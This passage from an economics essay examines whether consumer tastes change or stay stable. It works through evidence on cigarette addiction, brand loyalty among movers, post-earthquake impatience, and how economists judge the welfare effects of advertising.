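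Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, therefore solved the model for the one sensible path and estimated that instead. On this path, current use depends on last year's use and on past, present and future *prices*, while next year's use drops out. They looked for foresight in the coefficient on next year's price. In simulations, this method found no foresight in consumers who had none and found it in those who did. They then returned to the Canadian data:

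| Good | Last year's use | This year's price | Next year's price (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 0.879 | −0.093 | −0.140 (0.015) |
| Milk | 0.772 | −0.478 | 0.285 (0.169) |
| Eggs | 0.832 | −0.087 | 0.021 (0.050) |
| Oranges | 0.751 | −0.634 | 0.136 (0.120) |

Only cigarettes pass the test, because smokers cut down before a price rise. For the other goods, the coefficient on next year's price is not clearly different from zero. The estimated short-run and long-run elasticities for cigarettes are 0.23 and 0.59.

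This answers the milk objection fairly well, but I have two reservations. The simulated lives were 500 periods long, whereas the Canadian series begin in the 1960s and have fewer than fifty yearly figures each, so tests on them could miss a modest amount of planning. The negative coefficient for cigarettes might also partly reflect governments raising tobacco taxes once smoking is already falling, when voters mind less, and national yearly totals can't easily rule that out.

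### Smokers who plan but don't keep to the plan

Tax announcements provide a better test, because the news arrives on a known date and the price changes later. Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, first showed that the earlier evidence for the model was "very fragile". They then used monthly data to study state cigarette tax increases that legislators had passed but that had not yet taken effect. Consumption fell before the taxes rose, as the model predicts. Smokers who expect higher prices also have a reason to stock up, which would raise purchases while smoking falls.

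They did not conclude that smokers are rational in Becker and Murphy's sense, because a smoker who gives extra weight to the present would respond in the same way. Suppose the two-year smoker gives everything in the future 0.8 of its full weight. This year's smoking then rises from 8 to 8.5 at a constant price, and falls to 7 when the smoker expects a price of 5 next year. An ordinary impatient smoker, who counts each year at 0.8 of the one before, makes the same choices.

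The two smokers differ in what they would have wanted a year earlier. The impatient one would already have planned to smoke 8.5. The other, whom economists call present-biased, would have seen both years as equally distant and planned to smoke 8. When the year arrives, this smoker breaks the plan, and would have welcomed a tax that enforced it. Under Becker and Murphy's model, a government should tax cigarettes only for the harm that smokers do to other people. If smokers are present-biased, there is also a case for taxing the harm they do to their later selves. Dragone and Raggi note that the two versions have solutions of the same form, so data on consumption and taxes cannot sharply distinguish them.

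Later work has tried to separate them anyway. Piccoli and Tiezzi (2023), in *Eggs When Young, Chicken When Old*, followed individual smokers in a Russian survey and estimated a model of addiction that allows for present bias, separately for young and adult smokers. They rejected present bias in both groups, although the young discounted the future much more heavily than adults. Supporters of the American law that raised the age for buying tobacco to 21 defended it partly on the ground that young people don't keep to their plans. On Piccoli and Tiezzi's estimates, young smokers do keep to their plans but care less than adults about their future health. The result depends on the model's formula for utility, however, and may not hold for American teenagers.

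### Tests that assume no formula

All these estimates could fail because the economist chose the wrong formula, even if people do have stable tastes and plan ahead. Revealed-preference tests avoid this problem by checking whether *any* utility function could produce the observed choices. Ian Crawford, and later Thomas Demuynck and Ewout Verriest, developed such tests for models of habit, in which utility depends on past as well as current purchases. The household's shopping records determine its state, so the economist can't invent a new one to explain a puzzling month, as they could with unmeasured capital.

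If preferences may vary freely over time, one person's choices can't rule anything out. *Dynamic and Stochastic Rational Behavior* (Kashaev, Aguiar and colleagues, 2023) therefore tests a model on many people at once. Each person may have a new utility function in every period, but the model is testable because it requires that the spread of utility functions across the population not depend on the options people faced earlier. In an experiment in which 2,135 people chose between pairs of lotteries, 8 percent made choices that no fixed ranking could explain, but the model that lets utility functions change fitted the whole group.

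Addiction violates this assumption. If cheap cigarettes last year make people want cigarettes more this year, a group's current preferences depend on its past prices. Comparing groups that face the same prices now but faced different ones before would therefore be a good test for habit, but it would not show whether the earlier prices had changed people's capital or their tastes.

### What a passed test would show about tastes

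Becker and Murphy anticipated the complaint that "only language" separates their account of events and addiction from one based on changing preferences. They reply that many rival theories give a person two personalities that fight for control, one that wants to smoke and one that wants to stop, while in their own model the person carries out one consistent plan. This distinguishes their model from the theories they mention, but it does not answer someone who thinks that a single person's tastes change and that the person foresees the change.

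The two-year smoker could be such a person. Next year's first cigarette is worth 12 + ½c₁ before subtracting its price. On Becker and Murphy's reading, the smoker's tastes never change and ½c₁ comes from consumption capital. On the other reading, smoking this year makes the smoker like cigarettes more next year. If the smoker foresees this and gives next year's tastes full weight, both readings imply 8 cigarettes a day at a constant price and 6 when a price rise is coming. Dragone and Raggi describe the smoker as anticipating how current behaviour will affect "future preferences", in a paper that defends the rational addiction model. A response to announced taxes is therefore evidence that smokers look ahead, but the capital and taste explanations remain observationally equivalent.

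Another smoker might foresee the new taste but refuse to endorse it. This smoker knows that next year's self will follow its cravings, but judges the result by this year's tastes and so gives the extra liking no value. Smoking this year then has a further drawback, because it leads to purchases next year that this year's self considers a waste. The best choice falls to 0.8 cigarettes a day, whatever price the smoker expects next year. In this example, a higher price reduces next year's smoking but does not change the wasted part.

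So the price test does detect something about tastes, namely whether people look ahead and treat their later wants as their own, but it does not detect whether tastes change. A person who does not respond to an announced tax might be short-sighted, or might look ahead and dread the craving, and an economist who sees only the sales figures would call both of them myopic. The amount they smoke might distinguish them, since the short-sighted smoker in the example has 10 cigarettes a day and the one who dreads the craving has less than one.

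## Evidence that tastes change, and whether it can be redescribed

Economists can tell from cigarette sales whether smokers look ahead, but not whether they have come to like smoking less. Another approach is to let tastes vary and find the smallest variation that fits what people bought. *Prices versus preferences* (Adams, Blundell and colleagues, 2015) did this for British smokers.

### The smallest change of taste

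They write a smoker's utility in year t as

utility = v(tobacco, other goods) + αₜ × tobacco

The base function v never changes. The number αₜ measures how much more or less a unit of tobacco is worth in year t than v alone implies. If αₜ is zero in every year, tastes are stable.

The smoker's purchases fit this formula if, for every pair of years s and t,

vₛ − vₜ + αₜ × (tobacco in s − tobacco in t) ≤ λₜ × (cost of s's purchases − cost of t's purchases, both at year t's prices)

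Here vₛ is the base utility of what the smoker bought in year s, and λₜ is the value of an extra pound in year t. The left side is what the smoker would have gained in year t by switching to year s's purchases. The right side is the value of the extra money the switch would have taken. A smoker who chose well in year t can't have passed up a switch that was worth more than it cost. When every α is zero, these are the conditions that Sydney Afriat published in 1967, and they hold exactly when some fixed utility function fits the purchases. Adams and colleagues search for the α's that satisfy the conditions with the smallest sum of squares.

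Suppose that in year 1 a smoker spends £40 on 10 packets of cigarettes at £2 each and 20 units of other goods at £1 each. In year 2 the price of a packet falls to £1 and other prices stay the same. The smoker now has £30, exactly enough to buy the same combination again, but buys 8 packets and 22 units of other goods instead. The smoker could have bought this second combination in year 1 for only £38 but chose the first, so no fixed utility function fits both choices.

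To find the smallest repair, we can set α₁ and v₁ to 0 and λ₁ to 1. The year 1 condition then gives v₂ ≤ 38 − 40 = −2. The year 2 condition gives −v₂ + 2α₂ ≤ 0, so α₂ is at most −1. A packet must therefore have become worth at least £1 less to the smoker, in year 1 pounds.

If an extra pound is worth the same in both years, a smoker with unchanged tastes would have bought the same 8 packets and 22 units with £38 to spend and packets still at £2. Adams and colleagues call this £2 the virtual price. It equals the shop price minus α/λ, which they call the "taste wedge". They describe an anti-smoking campaign that works as a "taste-tax", because smokers respond as though tobacco had become more expensive. Any change in the taste for tobacco can therefore be rewritten as a change in its virtual price, much as Stigler and Becker rewrote a growing love of music as a falling shadow price.

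They also prove that if the amount of tobacco differs in every year, some set of α's will always fit, whatever happened to prices and other purchases. So a good fit is no evidence that tastes changed. Only the size of the smallest change that fits is informative, and it is a lower bound because the method attributes to price everything that price could explain. For example, if the price of a packet had risen from £1 to £2, and the smoker had received enough money to buy the same things as before but bought less tobacco, the conditions would have required no change of taste, however much less tobacco the smoker bought.

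### British smokers from 1980 to 2000

Adams and colleagues used data for every second year from 1980 to 2000 from the Family Expenditure Survey, which records the spending of about 7,000 households a year. They took people aged 25 to 35 in 1980 and divided them by whether they had left school by 15, the legal minimum age. Within each education group they followed light, moderate and heavy smokers, defined by rank in the share of spending that went on tobacco. Since the survey interviews different households each year, they had to assume that changes in taste do not change people's rank within a group.

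Rising incomes can hide a conflict between a group's earlier and later choices, so the researchers estimated what each group would buy with a budget just large enough to repeat its previous purchases. On these budgets, tobacco's share of spending among moderate smokers with less education fell from 8.3 percent in 1980 to 6.7 percent in 2000. Among moderate smokers with more education, it fell from 3.6 percent to 0.6 percent.

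The price of tobacco relative to other goods rose for most of the period, but Adams and colleagues concluded that this could not explain the whole fall in any group. They do not estimate what percentage of the fall was due to price and what percentage to taste. Among light and moderate smokers, those with more education had moved further from tobacco than those with less, and the difference was statistically significant. Education made no clear difference among heavy smokers, and in several years the wedge for those with less education was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

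Part of the wedge reflects differences in taste between people. Adams and colleagues gave all six groups the same base utility function and measured each against the heavy smokers with less education in 1980, so people who faced the same prices and smoked less needed a negative α from the beginning. Stigler and Becker also denied that tastes differ between people, but only the movement of the wedge over time bears on whether anyone's tastes changed.

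The obvious way to redescribe this change is as a response to health news. Between 1984 and 1996, the share of more educated people who believed that smoking causes heart disease rose from 45.2 to 83.3 percent, and among less educated people it rose from 39.8 to 72.4 percent. (Adams and colleagues also give an overall figure of 25.8 percent for 1984, which cannot be right if the figures for the two groups are.) The gap in knowledge widened from about 5 points to about 11, and the more educated group, which learned more, also moved further from tobacco. A smoker who had always wanted a long life and then learned what cigarettes do would produce the same wedge. Adams and colleagues call the pattern suggestive and leave a formal test to later work.

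Income may also explain the gap between education groups. An earlier version of the work, Adams (2013), *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, separates "raw" taste, α, from "effective" taste, α/λ, where λ is how much an extra pound is worth to the smoker. The groups did not differ significantly in raw taste, and Adams could not rule out that less educated people would smoke less if they had more money. The difference in raw taste became significant only under a further assumption about how the value of a pound changes over a lifetime.

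Because the method adjusts α to fit every conflict between choices, it may record some inconsistency as a change of taste. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two years of supermarket purchases by 1,055 Chinese shoppers with the same people's choices in an investment experiment. Shoppers whose purchases came close to fitting a single utility function were no more consistent than others in the experiment. Supermarket choices were also more random than those in the experiment, and varied with the season, the time of day and discounts.

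The method may also overstate the effect of price. A new tobacco tax usually comes with public debate about smoking, and *Price Isn't Everything* reports evidence that accounting for such influences substantially reduces the estimated response to the tax. But if the debate informs smokers, a defender of stable tastes can explain its effect too, as a response to new information.

### Coffee brands, the welfare state and a new textbook

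An economist who has only purchase data must hold current prices and information constant to detect a change in tastes, and one way to do this is to study people who move. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2012) combined the grocery purchases of tens of thousands of American households with a survey of where they had lived. A family that moves to another state faces the same shelves, prices and advertisements as its new neighbours, so any remaining difference in the brands it buys must come from its past or from the kind of family it is.

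"The Evolution of Brand Preferences: Evidence from Consumer Migration" found that about 60 percent of the gap between the old state's buying habits and the new state's closes as soon as a family moves. Half of what remains takes more than twenty years to close. If 60 percent of coffee buyers in the old state choose a brand that only 40 percent choose in the new one, the share among movers would drop to about 48 percent immediately and still be near 44 percent two decades later.

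If tastes are stable, purchases should jump immediately when prices and availability change, as they do. The slow change that follows is harder to attribute to information, since a family can try the local coffee for a few dollars. It is also too slow to be explained by Stigler and Becker's account of habit, in which a shopper avoids constant searching but looks again every few weeks or months. Consumption capital can easily explain it, and Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow model what movers bring with them as a stock of "brand capital" built up by past purchases. But we cannot tell from the purchases whether movers have such a stock or just a liking for the familiar brand that slowly fades.

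Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, used the division of Germany to test whether living under communism changed what people want from government. East Germans lived under communism until 1990 and West Germans did not, for reasons unrelated to what either group wanted from government. In surveys from 1997 and 2002, East Germans were more likely to want the state to provide financial security for people such as the unemployed, the sick and the old. The difference was larger for older people, who had lived under communism longer, and it remained after allowing for income. The two groups were converging at a rate that would close the gap in one to two generations.

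Controlling for income addresses the simplest redescription, that East Germans favored redistribution because they were poorer and expected to gain from it. But wanting the state to look after the unemployed is usually a derived preference, which depends on what a person thinks causes unemployment. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found that East Germans were also more likely to think that social conditions determine how a person's life turns out. Two people with the same aversion to undeserved hardship will disagree about welfare if they disagree about how much hardship is undeserved. The pattern by age does not distinguish a difference in tastes from a difference in beliefs or skills, because all three would be more settled in someone who had spent forty years under the old system.

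*Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni et al., 2017) uses a cleaner source of variation. Chinese provinces introduced a new high-school politics curriculum in different years between 2004 and 2010, so students of nearly the same age studied different textbooks depending on their province. In a later survey of university students, those taught the new curriculum had more favourable views of how China is governed, different views of democracy and more scepticism towards free markets. The evidence on their behaviour was mixed.

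The staggered timing makes it likely that the textbooks caused the differences. It is much weaker evidence that the textbooks changed what students ultimately want, because a textbook is a source of information, accurate or not. A student who reads that markets often fail may trust them less while wanting prosperity as much as before. To distinguish changed beliefs from changed tastes, a researcher could give students from both groups convincing evidence about how markets perform and see whether their views converged. If students who now agreed on the facts still held different views, the assumption of stable tastes would be harder to defend.

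### An experiment on Stigler and Becker's own terms

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum: An Experimental Investigation*, Dasgupta and co-authors (2014) tested directly whether tastes are stable. They used a randomized intervention that gave some people new opportunities, and followed the participants over time with tasks that measured attitudes to risk, willingness to compete and confidence. Because assignment was random, the people who got new opportunities did not differ systematically beforehand from those who didn't.

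People differed greatly from one another at any one time. Over time, risk-taking and competitiveness followed the pattern implied by Stigler and Becker's framework, in which preferences depend on a person's circumstances through a stable rule. Confidence seemed to depend on past experience as well.

Neither result is much evidence against the convention. Consumption capital was introduced to describe dependence on past experience, and confidence is arguably a belief about one's own ability, which experience ought to change. The support for stable tastes is also limited unless the researchers fix in advance which circumstances count. A clearer test would be to return people to earlier circumstances, where the framework predicts they will make the same choices again.

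### An earthquake and two kinds of evidence

Most economists treat impatience as a taste, although Stigler and Becker argued that people with stable tastes would not be impatient. Researchers have often tested whether wars and disasters make people impatient by asking survivors to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. But someone who has lost money will take the smaller sum even if they are no more impatient than before, because they need it.

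Molnar, Rondinelli and Wong (2026), in *Identifying Time Preference Shocks*, separate these explanations by looking at spending as well as answers:

| What happened | Stated patience | Spending now |
|---|---|---|
| The person became more impatient | falls | rises |
| The person has less money | falls | falls or stays the same |

Economists call such conditions sign restrictions because they specify the direction of a change but not its size. In the simplest version of Molnar and colleagues' model, a person with total resources Y for two periods spends Y/(1 + β) in the first, where β is the weight on the second. With €40,000 and β = 1, the person spends €20,000 now. If β falls to 0.9, spending rises to about €21,050. If β stays at 1 and resources fall to €36,000, spending drops to €18,000. After either change, the person might say that they would rather have the money today.

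The method assumes that having less money lowers stated patience, which Molnar and colleagues checked in data from before the earthquake. It also assumes that households can spend more, so they excluded those with almost no savings, about 28 percent of the sample. Most importantly, it assumes that the event affects people only through their patience or their resources. A sudden need for money violates this assumption, because a family that has to buy something now will both prefer cash today and spend more.

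The earthquake that struck L'Aquila in central Italy on 6 April 2009 killed 309 people and displaced 70,000. Molnar and colleagues excluded households in damaged places and studied those that had felt the shaking without damage, who received no reconstruction money. Because local geology made the shaking uneven, they could compare these households with others about as far from the epicentre, in places where no shaking was recorded. Disposable income in the two groups moved in parallel before and after the earthquake. The data came from the Bank of Italy's household survey, which records income and spending and asked about taking money now or later in two waves before the earthquake and two after.

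Stated patience, on a scale where 100 means that a later sum is worth as much as the same sum today, fell by 5 to 6 points from about 92, equivalent to moving from the middle of the national distribution to about the 25th percentile. The shaken households' spending on non-durable goods rose by about €2,100 a year, or 11 percent, relative to that of similar households with the same income in the rest of Italy. They also saved less for seven years.

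The rise in spending is much less certain than the fall in patience. Because the shaking reached only a few municipalities, Molnar and colleagues randomly reassigned the label "shaken" among municipalities to see how often chance would produce a gap as large as the real one. The p-value was 0.01 for stated patience but 0.41 for spending, measured against nearby unshaken households, so chance alone would often produce a spending gap that large. The sign restrictions require both changes. If spending did not rise, the case against financial hardship depends mainly on the finding that incomes moved in parallel.

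If impatience did rise, a defender of stable tastes could say that people came to expect shorter lives, which is a change of belief. In Molnar and colleagues' equations, a lower chance of surviving the year has exactly the same effect as a lower β. They calculate that survival beliefs alone could explain a five-point fall in β only if a 40-year-old cut their expected remaining life from 42 years to 21, which they reasonably consider implausible. Survival beliefs therefore can't be the whole explanation, but they could be part of it.

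They also looked for signs that people feared another disaster. Only about 12 percent of the affected households had home insurance and take-up did not increase, although this is weak evidence in a country where the state often pays for rebuilding. Attitudes to risk did change, but they returned to normal within two surveys, while saving stayed low.

New needs are harder to rule out. A family that no longer feels safe at home may go out more, and the extra spending is roughly the price of one restaurant dinner for two each week. The stable-tastes account would describe this as a rise in the shadow price of a pleasant evening at home. Household repairs and the number of people living in the house did not visibly increase, but the survey's spending data are not detailed enough to show what the extra money bought. Saving was lower for seven years, which suggests something more lasting than a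 few months of anxiety.

Molnar and colleagues think the cause was stress, which can make people give more weight to the near future. Patience fell most among people over 70 and people already in poor health. Shaken households also reported a decline in health about equal to ten years of ageing. But a defender of stable tastes can treat worse health as a loss of capital. Someone who expects to be less able to enjoy a holiday in ten years has a reason to take it now, even if their tastes haven't changed. The health data support both explanations equally well.

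### What the stronger designs have in common

The tobacco study uses only purchase data. The studies of movers and of the earthquake provide stronger evidence that tastes change because they leave a defender of fixed tastes more to explain. In the study of movers, the defender must explain why movers and their neighbours buy different brands from the same shelf at the same price. In the earthquake study, the defender must explain Italian households' answers to a survey question, alongside records of their spending and income.

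Additional evidence helps only if rival explanations predict different things about it. Asking the survivors only about money would have added little. Similarly, a well-timed intervention helps only if it leaves prices and information unchanged. The Chinese reform was better timed for research than almost any migration, but its effect on tastes is less clear because teaching is meant to change what students believe.

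These designs are good at ruling out changes in prices and incomes, and sometimes in information, as explanations. They do not rule out changes in capital, because researchers have rarely measured it separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The one case with something like a measure of capital is the Italian households' reports of their own health, which changed in the direction that would support the stable-tastes explanation.

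Few surveys record both preferences and spending for the same people over many years. Molnar and colleagues suggest that researchers could describe an imaginary event to people, then ask how they would choose between money now and money later and how much they would spend. This would make the method much cheaper, but the spending would also be self-reported. If people are poor at predicting their own tastes, both answers may be wrong in the same way.

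## Advertising, and who gains when tastes may have changed

Economists who study movers or earthquake survivors often can't tell a change in tastes from a change in capital. Pollak pointed out that the distinction matters less for forecasting than for judging whether people are better off, and the music example shows how much it matters for that judgment.

### Four verdicts on three extra hours

The listener in that example goes from 2 hours of music a week to 5, whether because of growing skill, growing liking or a glowing review. The welfare scores come from the formulas already given, with m hours of music and z hours of other things:

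| What changed | Score of the old split | Score of the new split | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill, √(Sm) + √z | 3.54 | 4.47 | gain |
| Liking, judged by the old taste, ½√m + √z | 3.54 | 3.35 | loss |
| Liking, judged by the new taste, √m + √z | 4.24 | 4.47 | gain |
| Belief, after a false review | 3.54 | 3.35 | loss |

The listener in the last row expects 4.47, but the true quality of an hour is still 0.25, so the five hours deliver only √(0.25 × 5) + √5 = 3.35.

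In the case of growing liking, comparing 3.54 under the old taste with 4.47 under the new one doesn't show whether the listener gained, because utility scores only rank options under a single taste. If we halve every score in the new function, the listener makes the same choices, but 4.47 becomes 2.24 and the apparent gain becomes a loss. The skilled listener's gain remains a gain under any such rescaling, because the same function applies to both situations.

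Gains and losses can be measured in hours of free time, which do not depend on the utility scale. The skilled listener could do as well as before with only 6.25 free hours, so the skill is worth 3.75 hours a week. By the old taste, the new split is only as good as the best use of 9 hours, so the change is equivalent to losing an hour. Going back to the old split would be an equal loss by the new taste.

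The false review also loses the listener an hour. Every figure in its row matches the row for the old taste, so judging by the old taste amounts to treating the new liking as a mistake. If the review had been right, and the listener had underrated music until then, the figures would match the row for the new taste.

### Wants that production creates

Advertisers pay to produce changes like this one, and economists have long disagreed about which row describes the effect of advertising. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) argued that we cannot defend production as satisfying wants if production creates those wants. He imagined a man whom demons attack every morning with a passion for silk shirts, or kitchenware, or orange squash. We would have every reason to help him get these goods. But if he had cultivated the demons himself, and his efforts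 to satisfy them only stirred them up, he might do better with fewer demons.

Galbraith thought production created wants both through advertising and by making people want what they saw their neighbours enjoying. He took the size of advertising budgets as a sign that these wants were not urgent, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food. He concluded that an affluent society with more production may be no better off than one with less. He admitted that comparing a person's states of mind at different times rests on "technically vulnerable ground". Comparing 3.54 and 4.47 raises the same difficulty.

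Friedrich Hayek replied in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961). He agreed that people would not want most of the amenities of civilization if nobody produced them, but denied that this made the wants unimportant. Nobody wanted to hear Bach's fugues, for example, until they had been written and played.

Galbraith objected to a process that creates the want it then satisfies, like a town doctor who knocks down pedestrians with his car to keep the hospital full. He would not have objected to a want merely because it had an odd origin. Music also creates the want it satisfies, but the comparison with the doctor seems wrong there. The pedestrian was better off before the doctor hit him, while the table does not settle whether someone who has learned to love Bach was better off before.

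### Prestige at a lower price

Stigler and Becker quoted Galbraith and set out to contradict him. In their simplest version, a household makes a commodity Z from an advertised good:

Z = g(A)x

Here x is the amount of the good, A is the advertising that reaches the household, and g is the amount of the commodity the household gets from each unit of the good. The shadow price of the commodity is the price of the good divided by g, so advertising that raises g lowers the shadow price.

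Suppose a pair of trainers costs $100 and gives its owner one unit of prestige. An advertising campaign raises the prestige to 1.25 units, so a unit of prestige now costs $80. People buy more prestige because it is cheaper, and an observer who sees only the trainers thinks people now like them more.

Stigler and Becker claimed that this does more than change the wording. In the usual theory, a firm in a perfectly competitive market has no reason to advertise, but in theirs it may have a strong one. Suppose buyers can get prestige elsewhere, from cars, furs or parties, at $100 a unit. After the campaign the firm can charge $125 for its trainers, so if it sells 1,000 pairs it earns an extra $25,000, enough to pay for a campaign that costs $20,000. A firm with fewer rivals in the market for prestige gains less. If the elasticity of demand for its prestige is 2, the extra prestige lowers the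 price to about $89 a unit, and the trainers sell for about $112. The campaign then brings in less than $12,000, which doesn't cover its cost. So a firm may advertise more when it faces more competition, if its advertising can still set its product apart.

If g really rose, a buyer who pays $125 a pair still pays $100 for each unit of prestige, and the firm keeps the whole benefit of the campaign. But Stigler and Becker let g rise whenever the household comes to believe, "correctly or incorrectly", that it gets more from the good. If only the belief changed, the buyer pays $125 for one unit of prestige and loses $25 on every pair. The firm's sales are the same in both cases.

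It is hard to say what would make a belief about prestige false, since trainers that everyone thinks are impressive are impressive. A false belief is easier to identify in Stigler and Becker's example of berries that people eat to prevent scurvy. If the berries contain no vitamin C, the buyer is wrong to believe that the shadow price of health has fallen. Economists can therefore keep tastes fixed and still conclude that an advertisement harmed someone, but they have to know the true g, which nobody can infer from purchases.

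### Advertisements as things people consume

Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, put advertising directly into a fixed utility function, U(A, X, Y), where A is advertising, X is the advertised good and Y is everything else. As in their model of addiction, they did not use a home-made commodity. Advertising is a complement to X, meaning that it raises the value of one more unit of X, much as a film makes people want popcorn. Becker and Murphy mention a well-known psychological finding that people pay more attention to advertisements for a car after buying it, which makes sense if the car also raises the value of the advertisement.

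Becker and Murphy treated an advertisement as a good if people would pay to see it and a bad if they would have to be paid to see it. They asked why economists should say that an advertisement shifts tastes when they don't say so of horror films or opera tickets. They thought many advertisements are bads. An advertisement can sell a product by making people anxious, envious or guilty, just as a divorce can make someone drink more. Television companies have to compensate viewers for watching these advertisements by showing programmes they like.

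For example, someone values their old shoes at $100 and a new pair at $120. The new pair costs $50, so they keep the old ones. If a glamorous advertisement raises the value of the new pair to $170, they buy it and end up with $170 − $50 = $120, a gain of $20. Suppose a different advertisement makes them ashamed of the old shoes, whose value falls to $50. They also buy the new pair, but end up with $120 − $50 = $70, a loss of $30. In both cases they now value the new pair at $70 more than the old one, so they would respond to any change in price in the same way. Their choices therefore can't show which explanation is right, even if we assume that tastes stayed fixed.

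The two advertisements differ in that the person would pay up to $20 to see the glamorous one and up to $30 to avoid the other. Quiggin (2006), in *Becker and Murphy on Advertising*, welcomed this test and argued that, contrary to its reputation, the model supports Galbraith in most respects. People rarely pay to watch advertisements, so most advertising is a bad under this test. Billboards are the worst case, since they take people's attention without offering a programme in return, and Quiggin proposed taxing them at rates comparable to what television stations charge advertisers. He also noted that Becker and Murphy exclude informative advertising by assuming that consumers already know everything.

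The test works only if people can foresee how an advertisement will affect them. Someone who expects to enjoy a commercial but comes away ashamed of their shoes would have paid too much to watch it. The test may also count an advertisement as a bad just because it interrupts a film.

### Dixit and Norman's two standards

Dixit and Norman (1978), in *Advertising and Welfare*, accepted that advertising changes tastes and asked whether firms advertise too much. They judged the result by consumers' tastes before the advertising and again by their tastes after it. Bagwell's (2003) survey, *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, gives the steps of their argument, which an invented monopolist can illustrate.

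The monopolist spends $20 to make each handbag. The keenest buyer would pay about $100, and each further buyer would pay $1 less than the one before. The most profitable price is $60, at which 40 people buy. A campaign then adds $10 to what every buyer would pay. The most profitable price rises to $65, and 45 people buy. Profit before the cost of the campaign rises from $1,600 to $2,025, so a campaign that costs $400 leaves the firm $25 better off.

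Judged by the old taste, the first 40 buyers lose $200 in total because they pay more for the same bags. The other five pay $65 each for bags worth about $57.50 to them, a further loss of $37.50 in total. Subtracting the firm's $25 gain leaves a total loss of $212.50. Judged by the new taste, the first 40 still lose $200, but the other five gain $12.50 in total, so the loss after subtracting the firm's gain is $162.50. The campaign causes a net loss by either taste, and the firm profits only because $200 of the extra revenue comes from people who would have bought a bag anyway.

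Dixit and Norman concluded that when advertising raises the price, a small amount of it can be profitable without being good for society, and that firms advertise too much even when judged by the tastes the advertising creates. Their result depends on the price rising, and Bagwell finds mixed evidence that it does.

A deeper objection is that both calculations leave out the extra $10 that each of the first 40 buyers now gets from the bag. If we value the old situation by the old taste and the new one by the new taste, buyers gain $400 from the higher values and $12.50 on the extra bags, but lose $200 through the price. Adding the firm's $25 gives a total gain of $237.50. Franklin Fisher and John McGowan defended this comparison by arguing that people may value the prestige that advertising gives a product. If advertising supplies prestige, as Stigler and Becker thought, the $400 is as real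 as any other benefit. If it changed what people want, combining the two valuations is the same mistake as comparing 3.54 with 4.47. Whether the campaign was good or bad for society depends on which of two equally good explanations the economist prefers.

Shapiro's (1980) comment, *Advertising and Welfare*, raised another problem. Dixit and Norman assume that the bags sold before the campaign went to the people who value them most by the new taste. That holds in the example, where the campaign raises everyone's valuation of a bag by $10. If it worked only on some people, bags would move to new owners who now value them more, and Dixit and Norman's calculation leaves out that benefit.

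### Yogurt, cereal and television

Researchers can sometimes tell whether advertising informs people or affects them in some other way. Ackerberg (2001), in *Empirically Distinguishing Informative and Prestige Effects of Advertising*, studied a newly introduced yogurt, Yoplait 150, using records of what households bought and which commercials they saw. People who have eaten the yogurt already know what it is like, so commercials that inform should mostly affect people who have never tried it, while commercials that add prestige should affect both groups. Ackerberg found a clear effect on people who had not tried the yogurt and only a small, statistically insignificant one on those who had, and concluded that the commercials mainly informed people.

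*Advertising, learning, and consumer choice in experience good markets* (Ackerberg, 2003) later reached the same conclusion with a full model of how shoppers learn from eating yogurt and from commercials. But a commercial that changed what people wanted only until they first tasted the yogurt would produce the same pattern. "Informative" here also means only that the commercials changed beliefs, which could be false. Eating the yogurt soon corrects a false belief about it, but a false belief about a vitamin pill can last for years.

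Results differ for other goods. In a cable television experiment that Bagwell describes, families who saw more commercials for a brand became less sensitive to its price than families who saw fewer, as economists expect when advertising creates loyalty. A study of aluminium foil and dry dog food found that advertising made demand more sensitive to price. When American regulators let cereal makers advertise the possible health benefits of fibre in 1985, people ate significantly more high-fibre cereal, apparently because the advertisements gave new information to people who already wanted to stay healthy. Bagwell concludes that no single view of advertising is valid in all settings.

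In *Advertising, the matchmaker*, a study of how television networks promote their own shows, Anand and Shachar (2011) find that seeing a promotion can make some people less likely to watch the show. This is easy to explain if they learned from the promotion what the show was like, but hard if the promotion worked by creating a desire to watch.

A government can forecast how an advertising ban would affect prices and purchases without deciding whether advertising changes tastes. In *The effects of banning advertising in junk food markets*, Dubois, Griffith and O'Connell (2016) simulated a ban on potato chip advertising, using a model in which advertising can change how much weight buyers put on healthiness. They predicted that firms would respond by cutting prices, which would offset part of the health benefit. But to say whether people who eat fewer chips under a ban are better off by their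 own standards, the government needs to know whether advertising had misinformed them, entertained them or changed what they wanted.

### Judging welfare when the taste itself moves

If tastes did change, economists need a way to choose between the two middle rows of the music table. Hargreaves Heap's *What to Do about Preference Change* (2024) calls preference change a "blind spot" for economics and suggests turning to philosophy and politics for help. A few economists and philosophers have tried to deal with preference change directly.

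John Harsanyi addressed the problem in a 1953 article on the welfare economics of variable tastes. The most cautious rule would be to call a change an improvement only if both the old and the new taste favour it. The handbag campaign fails that test, but the rule can't settle the listener's case, because the old and new tastes rank the outcomes differently. In later work Harsanyi proposed that an observer could ask whether they would rather have one set of things with one set of tastes or another set of things with other tastes. He thought that, with enough information, everyone would give the same answer, because the same psychological laws govern us all. This would make 3.54 and 4.47 comparable, but it assumes a universal ranking much like Becker's extended utility function, neither of which anyone has measured.

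Carl Christian von Weizsäcker tried to judge whether people are better off using only the tastes they have at the time. In von Weizsäcker (2005), he asked how we can judge an economic system by a standard that changes with the system. He had offered a partial answer in 1971 for a world with two goods. Situation B is better than situation A if a series of steps leads from A to B and, at each step, the person prefers the next situation according to the tastes they have formed in the present one.

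The music example works this way if liking grows with listening. Under its growth rule, someone who keeps up m hours a week ends up with b² = m/5, where b is their liking for music. At 2 hours, b² settles at 0.4, and the best split for that taste has about 2.9 hours of music. Once the person is used to 2.9 hours, the best split has about 3.6, and so on towards 5. At 5 hours, no step back looks like an improvement. So 5 hours is better than 2 in von Weizsäcker's sense, although someone used to 2 hours would refuse to jump straight to 5, because by their current taste the even split scores 3.65 and their own scores 3.72. For anyone who listens at all, a small step is an improvement by their settled taste exactly when it raises a single fixed function, m + 2√(5z), which is 14.65 for the old split and 15 for the even one.

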